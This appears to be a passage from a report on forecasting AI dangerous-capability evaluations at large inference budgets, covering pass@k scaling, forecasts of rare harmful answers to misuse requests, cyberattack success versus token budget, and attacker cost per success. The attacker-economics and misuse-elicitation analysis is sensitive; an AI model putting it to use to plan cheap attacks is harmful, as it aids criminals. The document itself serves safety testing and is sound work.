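A reference budget may be far more than testers can afford to spend on every task. Testing 100 tasks ten times each costs up to $1 million at $1,000 per run, and up to $10 billion at $10 million per run. AISI also finds that tests are getting longer while faster release cycles leave less time to run them. Testers would save money and time if they could use cheap tests to estimate performance at large budgets. AISI is developing methods for this, but lists it as an open question.

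So far, researchers can forecast the results of many separate attempts fairly well under the right conditions. They are much worse at forecasting the result of one long run, which matters most for cyberattacks.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of n independent attempts. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

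(1 − p)ⁿ = 5%.

The last column below shows what a user who makes 1,000 attempts could expect if the true rate were at that limit.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

A hundred failures in a row can't rule out near-certain success for someone who tries 1,000 times. To show with 95% confidence that this user has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the user would make, so counting failures on one task saves no compute over testing at the full budget. To use less compute, testers have to get more information from each attempt or assume something about how success rates vary between tasks.

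### Why an average success rate isn't enough

Three hypothetical models each succeed in 1% of attempts, averaged over a large set of tasks. The even model has a 1% chance of solving each task. The all-or-nothing model always solves 1% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The mixed model's success rate varies from task to task and is below about 0.006% on half of them.

| Attempts per task | Even model | Mixed model | All-or-nothing model |
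|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

Testers who make one attempt at each of 100 tasks should expect about one success from any of these models. If they make ten attempts at each task, the even model's ten or so successes will fall on nine or ten different tasks, while all ten of the all-or-nothing model's successes will fall on the same task. Repeating tasks therefore shows how success rates vary across tasks, which testers need to know to make a forecast. It is still hard to tell a task the model can never solve from one it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

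### Fitting the spread of success rates

The mixed model's success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and here they are 0.1 and 9.9. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, showed that a beta distribution of task difficulty reproduces the pass@k curves of several language models. The formula is

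pass@k = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)] ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived what happens when k is large. The share of tasks still unsolved then shrinks roughly in proportion to k^−α. For the mixed model, each tenfold increase in attempts removes only about a fifth of the unsolved tasks.

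Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) turned this into a forecasting method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They count the successes on each task and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They also give the model more attempts at the tasks with the fewest successes, because the forecast for 1,000 attempts depends heavily on the hardest tasks. Whether a model solves an easy task 25% or 75% of the time hardly affects it.

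They checked the forecasts against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, on programming contests, school mathematics and attempts to get harmful answers from models. Their method came closest to the true results. The most common alternative, which fits a straight line to the early results on logarithmic scales, often predicted success rates above 100%. An older way of fitting the distribution consistently underestimated success rates at large k, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

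In one simulation with 64 problems, Kazdan and colleagues used only 256 attempts in total to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts per problem. The typical error was about 0.4 percentage points when they spread the attempts evenly, compared with 17 points for the older method. But they had drawn the success rates from a distribution in the beta family, so their method's assumptions were correct.

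Another simulation gave the model a 30% chance of solving half the problems on each attempt and no chance of solving the rest, so it could never solve more than half, however many attempts it made. When Kazdan and colleagues spread the attempts evenly, their forecast was too high because they had too few attempts on the impossible problems to distinguish them from very hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the hardest problems largely fixed this.

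The method requires fresh attempts with a fixed chance of success on each task, so it doesn't cover a model that revises its work after feedback or an attacker who adapts to earlier refusals. Kazdan and colleagues also couldn't measure success rates below about one in 10,000, and they note that large developers need forecasts for much larger numbers of attempts.

### Forecasting the most effective request

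An attacker can also vary the request instead of repeating it. Each request has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, and much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly at Anthropic, predicts how the highest probability among the requests grows as people send more of them. It uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods.

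The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the best request in 100 works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the best in 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The best request in 10,000 should then work about 0.2% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%.

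Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Across all test sizes | Extreme-value method | Simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
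| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

In these wider tests, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, because Jones and colleagues measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, they counted any answer that contained a key term, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

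A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can warn a developer that a rare failure will probably appear after release, but it can't show whether a model is above a 20% threshold, since the true rate behind a forecast of 5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. The forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of requests as the testers, though real attackers may change their requests once they learn what works.

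### From human time to tokens

Neither method applies to a single long run, where each step depends on the ones before. Testers usually extend these curves in a straight line against the logarithm of tokens. The argument for this is that longer tasks need more tokens, so each larger budget can let the model complete another group of tasks.

Evaluators can forecast how many tokens a task will need from AISI's estimate that the number rises with human working time to the power of about 0.7 to 1.0. At those rates, a task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task should need between 16 and 40 million. No model has completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, with fewer than 30 million tokens, which fits that range.

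The same relationship is much less accurate for the longest task a given model can do reliably. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens should make a time horizon 20 to 72 times as long, but AISI measured increases of about six and seven times. This is probably because the relationship describes the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed. A budget above that minimum makes success possible, but a particular model may still lack the skill to succeed 80% of the time.

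Human time is also a poor guide to how many tokens an individual task will take. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares experts' time ratings for coding tasks with the tokens agents used on them, and finds a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. About 11% of tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Those ratings cover a narrow range of task lengths, while AISI's tasks run from minutes to many hours, so the two results can both be right. Testers can use human time to choose between budgets of 1 million and 100 million tokens, but not between 5 million and 10 million.

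Task difficulty doesn't rise steadily with the time a human needs to do the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tester who extended the trend from the shorter tasks would overestimate progress on the longer ones.

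### Forecasts tested on long agent runs

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with real runs by AI research agents. Each agent worked for many hours or rounds to improve its score on a task, and the researchers plotted its best score so far. Forecasters, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and conventional statistical methods, predicted the rest of the curve from its beginning.

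No forecaster given only the first 5% to 20% of a single run did better than assuming that the score would not change. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and the agent's settings increased its error by 27%. The score curves have long flat stretches between sudden improvements, and the language models often predicted gains that did not occur.

Forecasts were more accurate when based on several runs of the same task. Both language models, given the first 20% of every run, predicted the median final score with an error about a third smaller than that of a forecast assuming no further progress. A simple statistical method did just as well.

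The language models were better at predicting which tasks had the most improvement still to come. Their rankings correlated at about 0.7 with the true order, compared with 0.54 for the best conventional method. GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation rose from 0.42 when it was given two runs per task to 0.63 with eight.

These forecasts covered only a fivefold increase in budget, from 20% of a run to the whole run. Going from a $100 test to a $10 million reference budget is a 100,000-fold increase. The best use of cheap runs may therefore be to choose tasks for expensive ones. Testers could run every task several times at a low budget, then use the full budget on the tasks where performance seems likely to improve most. They should also add a few tasks at random, because this selection will miss some tasks where performance would improve.

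Extending an early trend can also make a forecast too high. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks the quality of agents' solutions to open-ended problems as they use more tokens. The agents improved quickly at first, then slowed until one long run did worse than several separate attempts using the same total number of tokens. A forecast should therefore allow for an attacker who stops a slowing run and starts again.

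### Sudden first successes

The most dangerous errors occur when results at a small budget give no hint of what a model can do with a larger one. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model had to build simulations of electrical circuits. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, it succeeded in one of 48 runs. With 230,000, it succeeded in 32 of 62, or 52%. The 95% upper limit on the success rate, calculated from the first set of runs, was only about 10%.

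The testers could have predicted this by checking how the runs ended, because the model was using up its whole budget before it wrote anything. A model that runs out of tokens may do much better with a larger budget, while one that gives up or repeats itself probably won't.

In their study of inference budgets, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how each run ended. The table shows their results for runs in which models received automatic feedback on whether their answers were right. The last column shows what the results would be if every run stopped by the token limit had eventually succeeded.

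| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped by the token limit | Most that longer runs could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 4.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 0.3% | 69.0% |

This gives testers an upper limit without assuming anything about the shape of the curve, but the limit applies only to longer versions of the same runs, not to fresh attempts or better software. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter runs together reached 61%, which is above the limit in the table.

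### New software and misleading limits

Better scaffolding can improve performance at every budget, and a forecast from the old scaffold's curve would miss that gain. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a specialised system for finding and exploiting security flaws, in which one agent studies the code and another tries to attack it. Codex succeeded in 38.4% of attempts with its default token limit and 45.8% with four times as many tokens. With the same limit per task, Codex reached 46.3% and the specialised system 59.3%. Changing the software added 13 percentage points, which could not have been predicted from Codex's nearly flat curve. Goemans and colleagues warn that developers may not find the best scaffold before release, and that a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it.

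The information that testers give an agent can reverse the effect of a larger budget. In one task in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate redshifts, which astronomers use to measure the distances to galaxies. When the agents had no extra information, longer runs lowered their average score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they went further with a wrong approach. When they had some information about how to proceed, longer runs raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. A tester who withheld that information would wrongly predict that a larger budget makes the model perform worse for users who have it.

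Limits other than the token budget can produce a false plateau. Suppose testers allow 50 million tokens but only 100 turns, and the model uses 20,000 tokens per turn. Every run will end by 2 million tokens, so the curve will be flat from there to 50 million. Testers should therefore record which limit ended each run, and should not treat the curve as evidence of a plateau beyond the point where runs stopped using tokens.

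### Runs that outlast the test

Some runs will take longer than the time available for testing, however much testers can afford to spend. One model used up to a billion tokens on Epoch AI's MirrorCode tests. If it wrote a tenth of those tokens itself, at 100 per second, the writing alone would take nearly 12 days. Extra computers let testers run more copies at once, but they don't shorten a run in which each step depends on the previous one.

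If testers have three days and a user could run the model for a month, the testers must forecast how it will perform with ten times as much working time. Zhao and colleagues' single-run forecasts covered increases of five to twenty times, and none did better than assuming no further progress. A developer could reduce the gap between testing and use by continuing some runs after release and acting on the results, but this protects the public only if the developer can still restrict the model.

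### Minimum informative budgets

AISI plans to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped growing. Testers could then stop there instead of continuing every run to the reference budget.

This check could fail if a model's first success comes suddenly. On The Last Ones, a tester who tried 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks. Reach would have looked constant at zero, and the tester might have stopped just before the attack became possible. Human working time helps because the tester could have used it to estimate that a 20-hour task would need tens of millions of tokens. Partial progress also helps, and AISI measures it by counting how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completes.

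Testers could also look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, which AISI suggests as a way to avoid overspending. A safer plan would be to use that budget for most runs, set a higher minimum for long tasks based on how long they take humans, since some tasks may need more, and run a small sample up to the reference budget. Testers could use that sample to check whether the forecast was right for that model.

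## Who can afford large budgets, and how fast the price falls

The budgets that changed AISI's cyber results are cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 on an average run and less than $60 on the most expensive one. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost under $1 for easy challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

At the price of $2 per million tokens used in the earlier examples, 50 million tokens would cost $100. AISI probably paid less, because a run ends when it succeeds and providers discount text that the model has already processed. Those tokens cost about a tenth of the normal price, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

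Testing is expensive mainly because testers need to run many tasks many times. Running each of 100 tasks ten times would cost $10,000 at AISI's average cost per run, but an attacker may need only one success.

### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting cost per success (total spending divided by successes) alongside the success rate, and gives two results from a leading model.

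| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting badly used encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Judged by success rate, the model looks better at the network attack, but a successful network attack costs more than four times as much.

These costs are averages, so an attacker may have to spend more. Someone who spends $965 on the network attack gets about 24 runs and has a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 71 runs, or $2,850. The estimate may also be rough. The 4.16% success rate could come from a single success in 24 runs, in which case the true cost per success could plausibly be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

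If no run succeeds, testers can't calculate a cost per success, so Irregular wants them to report how much they spent before stopping, which lets readers estimate a lower limit on that cost. If testers spend $10,000 on many independent runs of equal cost and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that a success costs more than about $3,300 on average. If they stop after spending $2, they can rule out only very low costs.

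### Why the cost per success falls and then rises

The next table applies the $2 price to the earlier serial-scaling curve. Each run stops when it succeeds or reaches the limit.

| Token limit | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | $3 | $108 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $6 | $71 |
| 8 million | 15.8% | $15 | $92 |
| 16 million | 21.2% | $28 | $130 |
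| 50 million | 30.0% | $78 | $259 |

Nearly all the money is wasted when the token limit is very low, because most runs end before the model can finish anything. When the limit is very high, most of the money goes to runs that went wrong early. Raising the limit from 3 million to 50 million tokens produces more successes, but each additional one costs about $330.

An attacker who will accept any victim should therefore stop each run at about 3 million tokens and try another target. An attacker who needs to get into one particular network may not have that choice, because a short run can't finish a long task. A regulator should use the success rate with a large budget to judge what is possible, and the cost per success to judge which attacks would be profitable. The model can carry out both the encryption attack and the network attack, but a criminal who expects to make $500 from each victim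 would profit only from the encryption attack, which costs $224 per success, compared with $965 for the network attack.

Irregular considers the measure most useful for criminals who can attack many targets, retry freely and expect few consequences. It is less useful for a state attacking one well-defended system, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders or cause a diplomatic crisis. Such a state needs a high chance of success in very few attempts, even if each attempt is expensive.

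Attackers' costs will also differ from testers' costs. Attackers with better tools may pay less, while those who can't reproduce the testers' software may pay more. Irregular suggests adding a margin for this difference.

### What an individual, a group and a state can spend

Brown puts the usual safety test at under $100 and a determined state's budget at $10 million. Irregular thinks that people who could not carry out complex attacks before could afford ones costing $100 or even $1,000. The $100,000 budget for a funded group, such as a criminal gang, is an illustrative figure halfway between $1,000 and $10 million on a logarithmic scale.

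| Actor | Budget for one task | Tokens at $2 per million | Runs at AISI's average of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $1,000 | 500 million | 100 |
| Funded group | $100,000 | 50 billion | 10,000 |
| State | $10 million | 5 trillion | 1 million |

Even the individual can spend at least ten times what the usual test costs. The state can afford an attack that works once in a million independent runs, if it can recognise the success and nobody notices the failures.

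A state would have to divide this money among thousands of agents, because a single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need nearly 160 years to write even a tenth of the 5 trillion tokens. The value of the last few million dollars therefore depends on how well the task divides. The state also needs enough chips to run the agents, and a thief who steals a model's weights but has only a few servers can't use a $10 million budget. Brown argues that governments and companies undervalue inference capacity, because the weights alone matter relatively less as models do more of their work during use.

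High inference costs may also favour attackers over defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the most powerful AI across all their systems, while attackers can afford to use it on one part. A company with 1,000 programs to protect would need $1 million to spend $1,000 examining each one, while an attacker could spend $1,000 on whichever looked weakest. The company has some advantages, since it can give the AI its source code and fix the flaws the AI finds.

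### What very large runs cost

A run that used most of a state's budget would need a very large team of agents. If 10,000 agents worked on one problem for 88 hours, they would do 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years.

If every agent wrote 100 tokens per second continuously, and this output was a tenth of all the tokens it used, the run would use about 3.2 trillion tokens. At $2 per million, that would cost $6.3 million. The cost would be much lower if the agents spent time waiting for calculations, or higher if the model cost more per token.

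The billion-token attempts on Epoch AI's MirrorCode tests were far smaller. At the same price, one attempt would cost $2,000, twice the individual's budget but easily affordable for a small company.

The MirrorCode attempts don't show how much the budget contributed. AISI reports that the model made progress that earlier models could not make, so the model and the budget changed together. Brown's history of OpenAI's systems has the same problem, since o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, a later mathematics model for hours, and current systems for days or weeks. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give an old model the large budget and the new model a small one. People also hear more about large runs that succeed than about those that fail.

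OpenAI's success rates on the geometry conjecture at different amounts of compute, which METR cites, are more useful in this respect.

### How fast the cost of a given score falls

A task that needs a large budget today may need only a small one in a few years, but estimates of how fast the price falls differ greatly. Most researchers measure the fall by choosing a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

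In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching given scores on six benchmarks and found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Ruiloba Portilla gives the median as 50-fold. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell about 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored higher for 12 cents per million. Each new low price between those dates came from a different model.

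Ruiloba Portilla extended the method to the whole cost of running a set of benchmarks, so a model that needs fewer tokens counts as cheaper. The median fall in cost was 73-fold a year, but the figure is unstable. An average weighted towards the more precise estimates is 32,000-fold, largely because o1 was so expensive when it first reached one of the scores. Without that score, the average is 27-fold.

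Gundlach and colleagues give a lower estimate. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On the science questions it fell 31-fold for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. They attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and partly to leaving out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

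Epoch AI also estimated in February 2026 that the price falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It called its earlier estimate less than ideal evidence because that estimate left out reasoning models and was vulnerable to developers training for particular benchmarks. Emberson and Roodman (2026) later estimated that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

The cost of reaching a given score can fall even as tokens become more expensive, as one of Epoch AI's examples shows. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 but the cost only by a factor of three, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

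*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, based on list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 for all models on sale that had benchmark scores. After adjusting for capability, Zhu found that the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with all of the decline in 2025 and none in the first seven months of 2026. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data reduces the estimate to about 29% a year, and the data can then no longer rule out that prices stayed the same. Zhu's estimate is lower than the others partly because it tracks the whole market instead of the cheapest capable model. But even the cheapest model in the top quarter by capability became only about 57% cheaper per year.

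A reasonable estimate is therefore that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, though the price of completing a dangerous task may fall at a different rate. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on a larger model's answers tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. Brown suggests that a capability costing $1 million might cost $100 one year later, which would require a 10,000-fold fall, more than ten times the fastest rate Epoch AI found.

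Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running whichever model holds the record on a benchmark grows 3- to 18-fold each year, so new abilities tend to reach rich users first. If the cost of a particular ability then fell tenfold a year, a task that only a state could afford at $10 million would be within the funded group's budget after two years and the individual's after four.

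### The price of running the same model

Those price falls come mostly from new models, which have to pass their own safety tests. Once a regulator has approved a model, the relevant price for that approval is the price of using that same model, which falls far more slowly.

Zhu tracked each model's own list price from month to month and found that it fell by an average of only 7% a year. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found just one case in their data where a developer changed the price of a proprietary model after release. Zhu points out that list prices leave out discounts for large customers, for reusing text and for work that can wait. If those discounts grew, some users' costs fell faster than list prices.

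When a model's weights are published, many companies compete to offer it. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares such companies three times over 43 days. Prices differed between providers but rarely changed, and some providers' answers became worse without any announcement. An attacker could therefore save money by switching providers, but might get a weaker version of the model.

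The average also doesn't show occasional large cuts. Epoch AI's price list shows that the price of GPT-3 fell from $60 to $20 per million tokens between November 2021 and September 2022. The price of Llama 2-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, fell from 20 cents to 13 cents in about four and a half months, a rate that would cut it to about a third in a year.

People who run a model on their own chips benefit from better hardware regardless of what providers charge. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls 30% a year. Better software for running models can lower costs further without changing the weights. At 30% a year, the cost of a $10 million run of one particular model would take about 13 years to fall to $100,000. At Zhu's 7%, it would take more than 60 years.

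### Adjusting the reference budget

A reference budget in money has to cover what the same sum will buy at the end of the approval period. If the price becomes f times lower each year and the approval lasts t years,

adjusted budget = original budget × fᵗ.

The table applies this to a $1,000 budget and a two-year approval. The last column uses the earlier worked example, where the model's projected success rate was 18% at $1,000 and rose 6 points with each tenfold increase in budget. The threshold was 20%.

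| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Adjusted budget | Projected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | List price of the same model | $1,150 | 18.4% |
| 30% | Computing hardware | $2,040 | 19.9% |
| Threefold | Llama 2-7B in early 2024 | $9,000 | 23.7% |
| Tenfold | Reaching a given score with any model | $100,000 | 30.0% |

For a model that stays on its developer's computers, about $2,000 would be sensible. This allows for prices falling faster than Zhu found, and because the developer controls the price, the regulator can require a new test before any large cut. A threshold based on the tenfold rate would fail this model because of savings that come mostly from other models. For published weights, $9,000 is safer, because nobody can stop competing providers from cutting their prices, and the copies will still be in use after two years.

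The assumed rate of price decline matters less when approvals last for a shorter time. Even if prices fall tenfold a year, a six-month approval would require a budget of only about $3,200. Developers could check prices each time they write their six-monthly reports under the EU code.

Under an agreement like MIRI's, which would stop most large training runs, the slower rates would matter even more. Zhu attributes the whole fall in quality-adjusted prices to the release of more capable models. If few such models appeared, the cost of using existing ones would depend mainly on chips and inference software.
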